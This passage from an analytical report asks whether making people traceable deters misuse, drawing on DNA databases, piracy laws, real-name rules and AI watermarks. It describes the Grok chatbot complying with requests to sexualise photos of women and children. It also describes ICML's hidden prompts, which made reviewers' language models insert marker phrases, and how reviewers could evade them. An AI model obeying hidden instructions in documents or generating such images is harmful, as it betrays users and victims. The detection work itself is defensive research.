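| Shared files daily | 11% | 6% | 7% |
| Used an anonymity service | 9% | 10% | 15% |
| Used an anonymity service, among daily file sharers | 21% | 29% | 30% |

The share of survey respondents who said they never shared files stayed high even though traffic had recovered. Both results could be right if casual users gave up and the remaining file sharers downloaded more. But the surveys had no comparison country, and legal music services were growing at the same time. Convictions for file sharing also reached a record in 2011, after police and prosecutors received more money for such cases, and some young people may have become less willing to admit to piracy. It is therefore unclear from the surveys whether the law had any effect after the first six months.

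Larsson and colleagues found no change in how much social pressure young people felt to obey copyright law, so the early fall in file sharing probably came from fear. A deterrent that depends entirely on fear is unlikely to last once people see that the threat is empty.

Avoidance grew more slowly than people had predicted. Before the law, 61 per cent of the young Swedes said they would start using an anonymity service if new legislation made them more likely to be held responsible, but by 2012 only 15 per cent of the age group used one. Surveys that ask people how they would respond to tracing may therefore be unreliable, although the stalled court cases also gave young Swedes little reason to hide. Daily file sharers, who had the most to fear, were the most likely to use an anonymity service.

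### France's warnings

France tried a gentler approach, also in 2009. Under the Hadopi law, named after the agency that enforced it, internet users caught sharing files received a warning by email the first time and by registered post the second. If the agency caught them a third time within a year, it could refer the case to a court, which could suspend their internet access for up to a month.

Two studies of this law reached opposite conclusions. *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (Danaher, Smith and colleagues, 2014) compared iTunes music sales in France with those in Britain, Germany, Italy, Spain and Belgium. French sales followed the same trend as the others until March 2009, then rose to 22–25 per cent above the level predicted from the other countries' sales. They showed no clear decline by May 2011.

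Publicity about the law seems to have changed behaviour before anyone faced a real risk of punishment. Sales began to rise when parliament was debating the law and French people were searching for its name online, more than half a year before it took effect and about 18 months before the agency sent its first warning. Nobody had received a penalty by the end of the study.

Danaher and colleagues also compared sales of music genres that people pirated more and less often. Sales of rap and hip-hop, which people often pirated, rose by 30 per cent, while sales of classical, folk, Christian and jazz music rose by 7 per cent. This is the pattern one would expect if the law reduced piracy, but neither increase was statistically clear. The study covers only digital sales, about a fifth of the French market. The international record industry's trade body paid Danaher to present the results and write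 a non-technical version, although the research was independent.

Arnold, Darmon and colleagues (2014), in *Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates*, surveyed 2,000 French internet users in May 2012. On average, respondents put the chance of being caught downloading illegally at 36 per cent. Respondents who thought the risk was 10 percentage points higher were only 1 point less likely to use file-sharing networks. When Arnold and colleagues allowed for the possibility that people who download without being caught come to see less risk, they found no clear effect of perceived risk on use.

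Their method makes that second result uncertain. To isolate the effect of beliefs, they looked at people who wrongly thought the law let the agency monitor friends swapping files on hard drives. These people also tended to overestimate the risk of being caught online, so they should have used file-sharing networks less if fear deterred piracy. The estimates are imprecise, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected.

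The two studies also ask different questions. Everyone in the 2012 survey lived under the same law, so comparing them cannot show how much publicity about the law changed the country as a whole in 2009. Arnold and colleagues think the rise in sales came from education campaigns and better information about legal music shops. Danaher and colleagues accept that their results cannot fully separate education from the threat of punishment. The publicity may well have raised music sales, but the case that fear of being caught did so is much weaker.

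Arnold and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why warnings might not deter people from starting. Someone who has never been warned can download until the first warning arrives and then stop without penalty, however likely detection is. A higher risk of detection should lead people who do download to download less, because heavy use brings the warning sooner, but the survey did not clearly show this either. An AI service that promised every misuser a warning before closing the account would create the same incentive. In Denmark, by contrast, police had already charged the men in the database, so they had no penalty-free warning left.

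Few of the French warnings led to anything further. By the end of 2013, the agency had sent 2.4 million first warnings, about 250,000 second warnings and fewer than 1,000 third warnings, and only 54 cases had led to legal action. The agency monitored only peer-to-peer networks, in which users send files directly to each other, so people could still download illegal copies from websites. Arnold and colleagues found signs that people with many friends who pirated were switching to these unmonitored sources.

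Piracy Monitor's *France* reports that the number of peer-to-peer file sharers in France fell from 8.3 million in 2009 to 1.3 million in 2025, and credits government measures with at least part of the fall. This drop alone is weak evidence of deterrence, because it covers only one method of piracy, and legal and illegal streaming gave people easier ways to watch and listen during the same period.

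### Real names for online comments

From July 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify users' identities before letting them post comments. Users could still post under a nickname, so other readers did not know who they were, but the authorities could find out. An AI watermark linked to a verified account would give users similar anonymity.

Malicious comments fell only slightly, from 13.9 per cent of all comments to 13.0 per cent after a year, or by about a fifteenth, according to the Korea Communications Commission, the national regulator. There was no comparison group, so even that small fall might have had another cause. Cho, Kim and Acquisti (2012), in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, found a larger fall in swearing and abuse, of up to 30 per cent. It came mainly from people who commented once or twice, while those who commented most often hardly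 changed. The Swedish pattern may have been similar, with occasional offenders giving up more readily than committed ones.

Users could avoid South Korea's identity-check rule by using foreign websites. In 2009 YouTube turned off comments and uploads on its Korean version instead of checking identities, but users could restore them by choosing another country in their settings. Storing identities also put lawful users at risk. In July 2011, hackers stole personal details of about 35 million people from the web portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. South Korea's Constitutional Court struck the rule down in August 2012, finding that it restricted free speech without clearly reducing illegal posts and had driven users to foreign sites.

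People may also behave worse under their own names if they think they are in the right. *Digital Social Norm Enforcement* (Rost, Stahel and Frey, 2016) analysed about 532,000 comments on 1,612 petitions on a German website between 2010 and 2013. Commenters could choose whether to show their names, and those who did were more aggressive than those who stayed anonymous. Many were attacking a politician or company they accused of wrongdoing, so a name may have made their protest more credible and won them approval.

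The study shows that identification deters only people who expect others to disapprove. It would do little to stop someone who makes a political deepfake and is proud of it, as Steve Kramer later said he was of the fake Biden calls. The study does not show that naming people makes them aggressive, because the commenters chose whether to give their names, and the angriest may have been the keenest to sign. They also had little to fear, since harsh criticism of a politician is usually legal.

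### Essays, phones and explosives

Teachers already know who submitted each paper, so plagiarism-detection software only makes them more likely to notice copying. Braumoeller and Gaines (2001), in *Actions Do Speak Louder than Words*, found that written warnings had almost no effect on political science students, but that students copied much less once they knew that software would check their work. In Youmans (2011), *Does the Adoption of Plagiarism-Detection Software in Higher Education Reduce Plagiarism?*, a randomly chosen half of the students in two classes at a Californian university learned that software would check their papers, but they copied about as much as the rest. By then, students may have expected such checks even without being told. Both studies were small, and neither shows whether an effect would last for a whole degree.

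Many governments require people to show identification when they buy a SIM card, so that police can link a phone number to a person. Mexico introduced such a rule in 2009 to fight kidnapping and extortion, and repealed it about three years later after a review found that it had not helped prevent, investigate or prosecute those crimes. In *Mandatory Registration of Prepaid SIM Cards* (2016), the GSMA, a trade body for mobile operators, said there was no empirical evidence that registration directly reduced crime. Its members pay for the checks, so it has an interest in that conclusion, and the lack of evidence may only mean that few governments have looked. Still, criminals can avoid being traced by using a stolen phone, a foreign SIM card or one registered to somebody else, much as a fraudster can use an AI account in another person's name.

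Taggants are a physical counterpart of watermarks. They are tiny coded particles, usually of layered plastic, that manufacturers mix into explosives and that can survive a blast. The code identifies the manufacturer and batch, and sales records show who bought that batch. During an American pilot program in 1979, taggants from a truck bombing in Maryland helped investigators find the killer. Switzerland has required taggants since 1980. In *Containing the Threat from Illegal Bombings* (1998), the US National Research Council advised against requiring them in American explosives at that time. Taggants can help solve crimes, but no study has established whether they deter bombers. Bombings are rare, so a change in their number would be hard to distinguish from chance. Bombers can also avoid taggants by making explosives at home from ordinary chemicals.

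### What the lasting effects had in common

The table compares the main cases. "Named" means the authorities or the institution concerned could identify the person, even if the public could not.

| Case | Was the person named? | Did people know? | Could they avoid it? | Did consequences follow? | Size of effect | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA database, Denmark | Yes | Yes, police took a sample | With great difficulty | Yes, through ordinary prosecution | Reoffending down 42% in the first year | At least two years, and less clearly three |
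| DNA databases, seven US states | Yes, once a laboratory had analysed the sample | Probably | With great difficulty | Yes, through ordinary prosecution | Reconvictions down 17% for violent and 6% for property offenders | Measured over five years |
| File-sharing law, Sweden | Rarely or never in the first years | Yes, through wide publicity | Yes, with anonymity services | Hardly any under this law | Traffic down 16%, music sales up 36% | About six months, though surveys suggest longer |
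| Hadopi warnings, France | Yes, to the agency | Yes, but many misunderstood the law | Yes, by using other sources | Many warnings, 54 legal actions by 2013 | Digital sales up 22–25%, or no clear deterrence | Sales effect lasted about two years |
| Real-name rule, South Korea | Yes, to the website | Yes, when they registered | Yes, on foreign sites | In some cases | Malicious comments down by 0.9 points, or abuse down by up to 30% | Unclear; struck down after five years |
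| Plagiarism software | Yes, already | When teachers told them | Partly, by rewriting | Depended on the teacher | A sharp fall in one study, none in another | Not measured |
| SIM registration, Mexico | In principle | Yes | Yes, with other people's phones | Little sign of it | No benefit found | Repealed after about three years |
| Explosive taggants | Sometimes, through sales records | Unclear | Yes, with homemade explosives | Yes, in at least one case | Not measured | Not measured |

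DNA databases had the most durable effects. People knew the authorities could trace them, could hardly avoid leaving a trace, and faced prosecution if police found a match. In Sweden, people knew about the law, but anonymity services were available and the courts did not act. The law's first six months show that publicity and a believable threat can change behaviour temporarily without any punishment. South Korea attached real identities to millions of comments, but the most frequent commenters barely changed their behaviour.

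How easily people can avoid being traced, and what happens to them if they are, probably matter more than whether the system names them. Mexico's SIM register was supposed to name every phone user, and a review found no benefit. Public registers named sex offenders to everyone and did not reduce their reoffending. The French case fits the pattern less well, because digital music sales stayed higher for two years with almost no punishment. People who had discovered iTunes may have kept using it because it was convenient, even after they stopped worrying about the law. The lasting rise in Sweden's digital sales could have the same explanation.

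This pattern rests on very few cases. Only the two DNA studies measured a drop in crime that lasted more than a year, and they share a technology and an author. They also differ from the online cases in several ways. The people studied already had criminal charges or convictions, the crimes were mostly theft and violence, and the police handled enforcement themselves instead of leaving it to copyright holders or websites. With so few cases, nobody can tell how much of the lasting effect came from people knowing about the trace, how much from the difficulty of avoiding it, and how much from the punishment that followed.

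## What happened when AI misuse was already traceable or punishable

No study of AI misuse is yet as clean as the Danish DNA study, but several recent episodes show how people behaved when they were easy to trace, risked legal punishment, or both. The best documented was on the social network X, where in early January 2026 people used their own accounts to publicly ask a chatbot to undress women and children in photographs.

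### Public requests to Grok

The chatbot Grok belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns X. Users can ask Grok's account on X to alter a picture, and it posts the result publicly. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that making a sexual fake used to require finding a tool, supplying a photograph, generating the fake in private and publishing it somewhere else. On X, users could do nearly all of this with a single public request.

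Anyone could see, without a watermark or a detector, that AI had made the picture, which service had made it and which account had requested it. Only the identity of the person behind the account was missing, since an account name doesn't have to be a legal name.

Misuse of Grok rose sharply even though it was already traceable or punishable. On 31 December 2025, Elon Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from that day to 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine days. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of the images were sexualised pictures of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse, estimated that Grok made about 3 million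 sexualised images of men, women and children in the eleven days to 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children.

Requests were just as traceable in the quiet nine days as in the busy ones, so traceability doesn't explain the difference in numbers. Publicity changed, and perhaps so did people's sense of what was acceptable, because the owner of the network had treated such pictures as a joke. This fits the study of German petitions, which suggested that being identifiable deters only people who expect others to disapprove.

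In the first days of January, X warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. The warning may have stopped some people, but sexualised pictures still made up a large part of Grok's output that week. Users could also see how many others were making the same requests. If each offender had asked for five pictures, for example, the 1.8 million images would have come from 360,000 people. If X had then suspended 1,000 of them, each would have had a less than 0.3 per cent chance of being suspended. With that many offenders, even perfect tracing leaves the chance of punishment tiny unless the company can act on hundreds of thousands of cases.

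### After X restricted the feature

On 8 or 9 January (accounts differ), X limited Grok's image-making on the network to paying subscribers. X later said this would help hold people accountable if they used Grok to break the law or X's rules, which is an argument for deterrence because subscribers normally leave payment details. According to Conger and colleagues, the number of images fell significantly.

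The fall is poor evidence that accountability worked, because the same change shut out everyone who would not pay. If free accounts had made 90 per cent of the harmful pictures and none of their owners subscribed, the total would have fallen by 90 per cent even if subscribers made as many as before. X could have separated the effect of accountability from the effect of charging by keeping the feature free but asking users to verify their identity.

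On 14 January, X announced a technical block on pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Grok then mostly stopped responding to requests for bikinis, but it still generated pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The block also did not cover Grok's own app and website, where people could keep making sexual images in private. A count of public posts would have missed anyone who moved there.

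Fontana and colleagues measured how many sexual fakes remained among Grok's public images on X. From 19 February to 27 March 2026, they repeatedly sampled Grok's latest public replies and collected about 2 million conversations. Grok had generated images in 51,477 of these, and the images were still available in 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 of the 50,041 as likely sexual fakes, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 per cent of the 50,041. In 57 of the confirmed cases, users presented themselves as the person in the picture, so that person may have consented. Excluding those cases lowers the share to 2.94 per cent.

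It would be wrong to conclude that X's measures cut the problem from 65 per cent of images to 3. The three estimates counted different things:

| Estimate | Dates | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% of images |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–8 January | Anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | About 65% of images |
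| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February–27 March | The user explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person, and Grok complied | 2.94–3.05% of conversations with an image |

The Center's definition does not mention consent, so it would include a swimsuit picture that a woman requested of herself. Fontana and colleagues collected no data from before the restrictions and say they cannot tell whether the share rose or fell. Their figure does show that the misuse continued, and if X enforced its own rule, the people responsible were paying customers making requests in public.

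The 3 per cent figure is weaker evidence of how many people tried. Fontana and colleagues counted only cases in which Grok complied, so a user whose requests were all refused does not appear. The same figure could result from a weak block if users were afraid to ask, or from a strong block if they were not. X could distinguish these possibilities using its own records of refused requests, but it turned down the researchers' application for data in late 2025.

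A small group was responsible for much of the misuse. The 1,526 pictures came from 839 users, 669 of whom appeared only once. The other 170 made 56 per cent of the pictures, and the nine most active made 309, or about 34 each. The true numbers were probably higher, since the study covered only a sample of Grok's replies. X had plenty of time to notice those nine users, unless they made all their requests in short bursts.

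As a rough estimate, if X had closed each of the 170 repeat users' accounts after the first confirmed picture, and none of them had returned under another name, it would have prevented 857 − 170 = 687 pictures, or 45 per cent of the total. This reduction would come from removing users rather than deterring them, and X would need to trace each picture only to an account. Any deterrent effect on other users would reduce the total further.

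### A new American law and three forums

Grok's users were easy to trace but faced little punishment. By contrast, the US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 introduced a criminal penalty, but offenders remained hard to identify. The act made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and required platforms to remove them on request. The House of Representatives passed it on 28 April, and it became law on 19 May. In between, on 5 May, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down after a company it depended on withdrew its service.

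Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, examined what happened next on 4chan and two other sites, which they anonymised as Website A and Website B. On 4chan, people post without names, and one board takes requests for sexual images. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board, 86 per cent asked for a fake of a real person. The victims were mostly private individuals, whom posters often described as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates.

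Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without the law and the shutdown. Each site also has sections for other kinds of pornography, which the law should have affected much less. They found the weighted mix of those sections that had best tracked the deepfake section from November 2024 to April 2025. If that mix then grew by 5 per cent, they would expect deepfake posts to grow by about 5 per cent too, and would attribute any difference to the law and the shutdown.

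Deepfake activity stayed higher than predicted on all three sites until the study ended in September. Website A had 737 more posts a week than expected and 111 more newly active contributors. Website B had 103 more posts a week in its AI-generated section, and the 4chan board had 3,294 more. Two other sections of Website B, for "fakes" and celebrities, showed no clear change.

As a check, the researchers repeated the calculation for each of the other sections, as if the law had targeted that one instead. The deepfake section departed furthest from its prediction on both Website A, out of 27 sections, and Website B, out of 51. It also departed furthest on 4chan, but out of only ten sections, which would happen by chance one time in ten. The 4chan result is also less reliable because the site was offline from 14 to 25 April, just before the House vote.

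Some of the extra posts may have come from former MrDeepfakes visitors. If so, the law could have deterred some users of Website A while the shutdown brought in more than enough others to replace them. The study cannot separate these two effects. But displacement is unlikely to explain the whole increase, because MrDeepfakes averaged roughly 134 posts a week (48,734 over about seven years), and Website A alone gained more than five times that. MrDeepfakes would have had to be far busier at the end than on average to supply so many.

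Better AI tools are another possible cause. A new image generator would increase posts in a deepfake section but not in sections for ordinary pornography, so in this comparison its effect would look like an effect of the law. Growth on Website A also began in March, before the House vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have reacted early to the American bill or to new British rules for online platforms, but better tools would also fit that timing. In places they write that the law caused the increases, which their study design does not support.

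The researchers' more cautious conclusion, that the law and the shutdown did not suppress deepfakes on these sites, is well supported and fits the wider research on deterrence. The law made punishment more severe but did little to help anyone find anonymous posters, and the researchers saw no sign that the sites were taking material down. The study ended four months after the law took effect, so it cannot show how users would respond to a series of successful prosecutions.

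### South Korea's arrests

In August 2024, news broke in South Korea of Telegram chat rooms where members shared sexual deepfakes of people they knew. Police began a crackdown, and parliament widened the law on sexual deepfakes. From November 2024 to October 2025, police recorded 1,827 sexual crimes involving deepfakes, solved 1,462 of them (80 per cent) and arrested 1,438 people, according to Financial News' *Police Conduct Intensive Crackdown on Digital Sexual Violence* (2025). That solution rate is far higher than for most online crime.

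Reports to the police fell from about 17.6 a day in the second week of September 2024 to 2.9 a day in late October, The Korea Times (2024) reported. That was still above the average before the crackdown, which The Asia Business Daily's *4 out of 5 Suspects in 'Deepfake Sexual Crime' Are Teenagers* gives as 1.85 a day. The September peak probably included many reports from victims who had just learned from the news that such pictures existed, or that the police would now take them seriously.

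The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026) gives a better view of the trend because its data series is longer. It counts the deepfake sex videos that South Korea's media regulator received for review.

| Period | Videos received for review |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,913 |
| 2022 | 3,574 |
| 2023 | 7,187 |
| 2024 | 23,109 |
| 2025 | 15,808 |
| January–August 2026 | 17,378 |

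The number fell by 32 per cent in 2025, the main year of the crackdown, but if 2026 continues at its current pace, it will reach about 26,000, above the 2024 peak. Offences also fell and then rose again in the drunk-driving crackdowns. Arrests may also have slowed. Police made 3,557 arrests for all kinds of digital sex crime in the first year of the crackdown, or about 296 a month. In the next campaign they made 1,506 between mid-November 2025 and June 2026, or about 200 a month, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Teenager Referred to Prosecutors for Producing and Distributing Deepfake Sexual Crime Content* (2026).

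Fading deterrence is only one explanation. The regulator's figures depend on both how many videos exist and how hard people look for them, and active policing uncovers more. The tools also kept improving. In Japan, police handled 123 cases of sexual deepfakes of children in the first half of 2026, up from 60 a year earlier, according to Jiji Press's *Child Sexual Deepfakes More than Double in Japan in 1st Half* (2026). Japan and South Korea count different things, but a rise in both suggests a common cause, such as easier-to-use software. South Korea's numbers might have risen further without the arrests.

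The same problem affects any attempt to calculate an elasticity. South Korean police raised the share of digital sex crimes they solved from 69.5 to 77.3 per cent, a relative increase of 11 per cent. If the Danish elasticity of −2.7 applied, offending should have fallen by about 30 per cent, but reported crimes rose by 35 per cent. This doesn't refute the Danish result, because victims may have become more willing to report crimes. Officials also attributed part of the rise in arrests to the broader law and better AI tools, according to the Korea Herald. A real deterrent effect could therefore go undetected while the technology is spreading quickly.

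The 80 per cent solution rate also covers only crimes that police knew about, and many victims of a deepfake never learn that it exists. An offender who shares pictures in a closed chat room faces a much lower risk of being caught for each picture than the official rate suggests.

*Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes* (Jung, 2026) describes a serving officer in Seoul whom police suspect of making more than 400 sexual deepfakes of people he knew between March 2022 and July 2026. He had reportedly been caught for a similar offence before he joined the force, and prosecutors had suspended the indictment. An undercover investigator spent months in a Telegram chat room before identifying him. The search warrant mentioned three images, and his devices held about 2,600 deepfakes. If the allegations are true, the earlier investigation did not stop him, and neither did a job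 that should have taught him how police trace people. One case proves little about offenders in general, but this one shows that a person can make many images for each one that investigators find.

Better marks might help in such cases, because much of the evidence is abroad and a mark that identified an AI service would give police another company to ask. South Korean police sent 26,697 requests for data to foreign messaging services and platforms and received answers to about 58 per cent, according to The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (2026). But an AI company abroad might be just as slow to reply, and a nudify app would probably not have added a mark.

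Many offenders also did not think of themselves as criminals. Teenagers made up 62 per cent of deepfake suspects in the first year of the crackdown. Cho Seung-no, who leads a cybercrime team in Seoul, said that many treated the pictures as entertainment to share with friends, and that young suspects often said they had not realised it was a serious offence. Suspects may say this to excuse themselves. But if it is true of many of them, explaining the law in schools could prevent more misuse than making offenders easier to trace, because people don't weigh the risk of punishment for something they don't see as a crime. In 2024, about one suspect in six was under 14 and so too young to face criminal penalties.

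### Reviewers who broke a promise not to use AI

In 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main conferences for AI research, found that hundreds of the scientists reviewing its papers had used AI after agreeing not to. Conference reviewers are relatively easy to deter in almost every respect. They are adults with reputations to protect, and the organisers know their names and can punish them without going to court.

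ICML had divided its reviewers into two groups. The first could use language models for some tasks, such as understanding a paper or polishing a review, and the second could not use them at all. Nobody who strongly preferred the permissive rule had to join the second group. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, the conference may reject every paper submitted by a reviewer who breaks the rules on AI.

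To catch violations, the organisers hid an instruction in each paper's file that a language model would read but a person would not see. The instruction was to include two particular phrases in the review. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was less than one in ten billion. In tests, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80 per cent of the time. This is a kind of watermark that the recipient of a document can impose without the AI company's help. Each review already carried a name, so the watermark only had to show that AI was involved.

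*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method caught 795 reviews by 506 people, about 1 per cent of all reviews and a larger share of those written under the strict rule. A person checked every case, and the organisers estimated a one in 10,000 chance of even one false accusation across the whole conference. They rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of the reviewers within the same review cycle.

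In theory, this should have deterred nearly everyone. Suppose that using AI saves a reviewer four hours and that losing a paper is as bad as losing 200 hours of work. By the formula for the highest acceptable risk, cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of being caught exceeds 4 ÷ 200, or 2 per cent. For someone who gave the file to a chatbot and pasted its answer into the form, the actual chance was probably closer to 80 per cent.

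The most likely explanation is that these reviewers did not know their real chance of being caught. The detection method was public for almost the whole review period, but busy reviewers may not have read about it. Some may also have forgotten which rule applied to them, or thought that a little help from AI did not count. Only 51 of the 506 had used AI in more than half of their reviews, so most seem to have broken the rule occasionally, perhaps when short of time.

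The method also caught mainly reviewers who were careless or unaware of the hidden instruction, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge. Reviewers who knew about it could delete it or remove the odd phrases from the review. We don't know how many of them stopped using AI and how many just hid it better. Without a comparable group that faced no threat of detection, we also can't tell whether the 1 per cent remained after a large deterrent effect or none.

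In 2026 ICLR, another large AI conference, instead targeted poor AI-generated reviews, such as ones with invented references. It used detection software to pick out suspicious reviews for people to examine, and threatened to reject the papers of anyone who had posted such a poor AI-generated review. Reviewers who used AI carefully had less to fear, so the rule may encourage people to check what a model writes without discouraging them from using it.

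The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* reports that a researcher found a hidden prompt meant to catch AI reviewers in her own paper after the organisers of NeurIPS, a third conference, had prepared it for review. She called hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that would not solve the larger problems of peer review, while Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, called them "viable and feasible". The publicity around ICML's rejections has given reviewers good reason to believe that a conference will look for AI use and act on what it finds. It has also shown them how to avoid this trap, so fewer detections next time could mean either less cheating or more careful cheating. Organisers could distinguish the two by reminding a randomly chosen half of reviewers of the penalty, then checking both halves for AI use with a second, unannounced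 method.

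## Estimating how much misuse a mandate would deter

No study has measured how much misuse a provenance mandate prevents, so any estimate has to combine a few measured rates with many assumptions. This requires separate estimates of how much marks raise the chance of identifying someone who misuses AI and how many people would stop as a result.

### The chance of reaching a person

For a mark to lead investigators to the maker of a harmful fake, the tool must mark its output, the mark must survive, someone must check it and ask the provider about it, the provider must find the account, and the account must lead to the right person. With assumed values for all five links, the chance is:

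0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.021, or 2.1 per cent

Each value is the share of cases that get through that link, among those that got through the earlier ones. The table compares the assumptions with the closest measurements. The last column gives the overall chance if that one link never failed.

| Link | Assumed value | Closest measurement | Overall chance if the link never failed |
|---|---|---|---|
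| The tool marks its output | 0.5 | 0.88 of files from popular tools in 2026; 0.38 of image generators in an earlier study | 4.2% |
| The mark survives | 0.7 | About 0.65 of images posted on X | 3.0% |
| Someone checks and asks the provider | 0.2 | None | 10.5% |
| The provider finds the account | 0.5 | None | 4.2% |
| The account leads to the right person | 0.6 | None | 3.5% |

The measurements for the first link come from tests of AI tools. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, made 17 pictures and videos with ten popular tools in September 2026 and found machine-readable marks in 15 of them (88 per cent). *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) found such marks in 19 of 50 image generators. Both results count tools or files rather than cases of misuse. Someone planning misuse may choose a tool because it adds no mark, so the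 share of harmful fakes that start out with one could be much lower than 88 per cent.

The survival rate comes from Ali (2026), *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*. Ali used OpenAI's detector to check 200 pictures from X, all apparently made with an OpenAI image model in April 2026. It found a watermark in 36, all among the 55 posted on or after 25 April, when OpenAI seems to have started adding it. That is 65 per cent of the 55, but the true survival rate could be higher because some of the other 19 may never have had a watermark. No C2PA metadata survived on any picture.

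Changing the first two assumptions to 0.88 and 0.65 raises the chance of reaching a person from 2.1 to 3.4 per cent, while changing them to 0.38 and 0.65 lowers it to 1.5 per cent.

Nobody has measured how often someone checks a mark and then asks the provider to find the account, but labels on social media suggest an upper limit. Rijsbosch and colleagues searched four platforms for words such as "war", "flood" and "trump", and found 43 deepfakes in a sample of the results, of which 14 (33 per cent) had an AI label. A platform can usually add a label automatically only if the tool marked the file, the mark survived and the platform looked for it, so this figure can serve as a combined estimate for the first three links. If every label led to a request to the provider, the chance of reaching a person would be 0.33 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 9.9 per cent. The real chance must be well below that, because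 platforms add labels without asking who made the file, and users add some of the labels themselves.

The last two links remain guesses. The nearest evidence is that foreign messaging services and platforms answered about 58 per cent of South Korean police requests for data, but those companies were mostly not AI providers. If a provider cannot find the account at all, the chance becomes:

0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0 × 0.6 = 0

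Better watermarks cannot change that result. It applies to any open-weight model run on a home computer, and to any provider that keeps no record of who generated what, which the European Code of Practice allows. Investigators may still find the offender through a phone network or a bank, but the watermark does not help them do so.

Multiplying averages also hides large differences between offenders. Suppose half of them are careless, with a 0.9 chance of using a tool that marks its output and a 0.9 chance that the mark survives. For the other half, who are careful, the chances are 0.1 and 0.5. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.7. With the other three links unchanged, investigators would reach careless offenders in 4.9 per cent of cases and careful ones in 0.3 per cent.

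Making more fakes adds only limited risk of being identified, because people tend to keep the same tool and the same account. If the tool adds no marks, or the account is in a false name, later fakes are as hard to trace as the first. When those links are fixed for each person, investigators can reach at most 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 15 per cent, of people, however many fakes they make. By comparison, if each fake carried a separate 2.1 per cent risk, someone who made 34 would have a 51 per cent chance of being identified. The nine most active Grok users in the sample that Fontana and colleagues studied made about that many fakes each, on average.

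### Why the Danish elasticity cannot be carried over

Assume that investigators already identify 1 per cent of people who misuse AI anonymously, and that marks raise this to 3.1 per cent. It is tempting to apply the elasticity from the Danish DNA study, which was −2.7, or a more cautious −2. If the elasticity is the same at every level of risk, the amount of misuse left is:

3.1⁻² ≈ 0.10

Misuse would fall by about 90 per cent, or by 95 per cent with an elasticity of −2.7. It is hard to believe that a system that misses 97 of every 100 offenders would almost eliminate the offence.

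The same Danish data can also support a far smaller prediction. Anker and colleagues found such a large elasticity partly because Danish police already solved many crimes, so raising the share solved by 4.7 percentage points was only a small relative increase. Crime fell by 32 per cent, or nearly 7 per cent for each percentage point. If each point had the same effect on AI misuse, a rise of 2.1 points would reduce misuse by about 14 per cent.

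Becker's rule gives a third answer, which is that the fraudster with $800 to gain and $10,000 to lose carries on. His expected punishment rises from $100 to $310, but that is still less than the $800 he gains.

The predictions of 90 per cent, 14 per cent and zero differ only in how they extrapolate from one level of risk to another. The Danish study cannot show which is right, because it has no data near a 1 per cent risk. The response to punishment can vary with its level. Durlauf and Nagin discuss six American studies of imprisonment and crime, whose elasticities range from −0.4 to zero. The study that let the effect vary found that the effect shrank as states imprisoned more people, and had become negligible in some states by the 1990s.

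The Danish result also depends on who was in the study. Anker and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that registration affected everyone in their data equally in 14 of 18 tests. The men whom the reform added to the database also differed from the least serious offenders, whom police still left out. If the effect varies among Danish men facing charges, it is unlikely to be the same for schoolchildren, fraud rings and foreign governments.

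### From fear of tracing to less misuse

A better estimate starts with what people do when they expect to be traced:

net reduction = share using marked tools × share of those who respond × (1 − share displaced)

"Respond" here means that someone stops misusing a marked tool for fear of being traced, even if they then switch to another tool or method. The formula leaves out fakes that a service refuses to make or a platform removes, since those result from blocking.

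Take a teenager who thinks of faking a recording of a classmate insulting a teacher. Assume that 70 per cent of such teenagers would use a mainstream service that marks its output, that 30 per cent of those would respond, and that 30 per cent of those who respond would find another way:

0.7 × 0.3 × 0.7 ≈ 0.15, or 15 per cent

The response of 0.3 is optimistic because it matches the effect of the Australian warning about police tracing, which people read just before they acted. A hidden mark without a warning would probably deter much less misuse. The classmate may also guess, even without a mark, who made the recording, in which case tracing adds little to the teenager's existing risk of being identified.

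For sexual fakes, the share of people using marked tools has to be lower, because most teenagers who make them probably use nudify apps that add no mark. If that share is 30 per cent and the other numbers stay the same, the reduction is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 6 per cent.

A fraud ring that clones voices for money has more reason to avoid marks and more skill at doing so. Assume that 30 per cent of its work uses marked tools, that fear of tracing would stop 10 per cent of that, and that 80 per cent of what stopped would move elsewhere:

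0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.006, or 0.6 per cent

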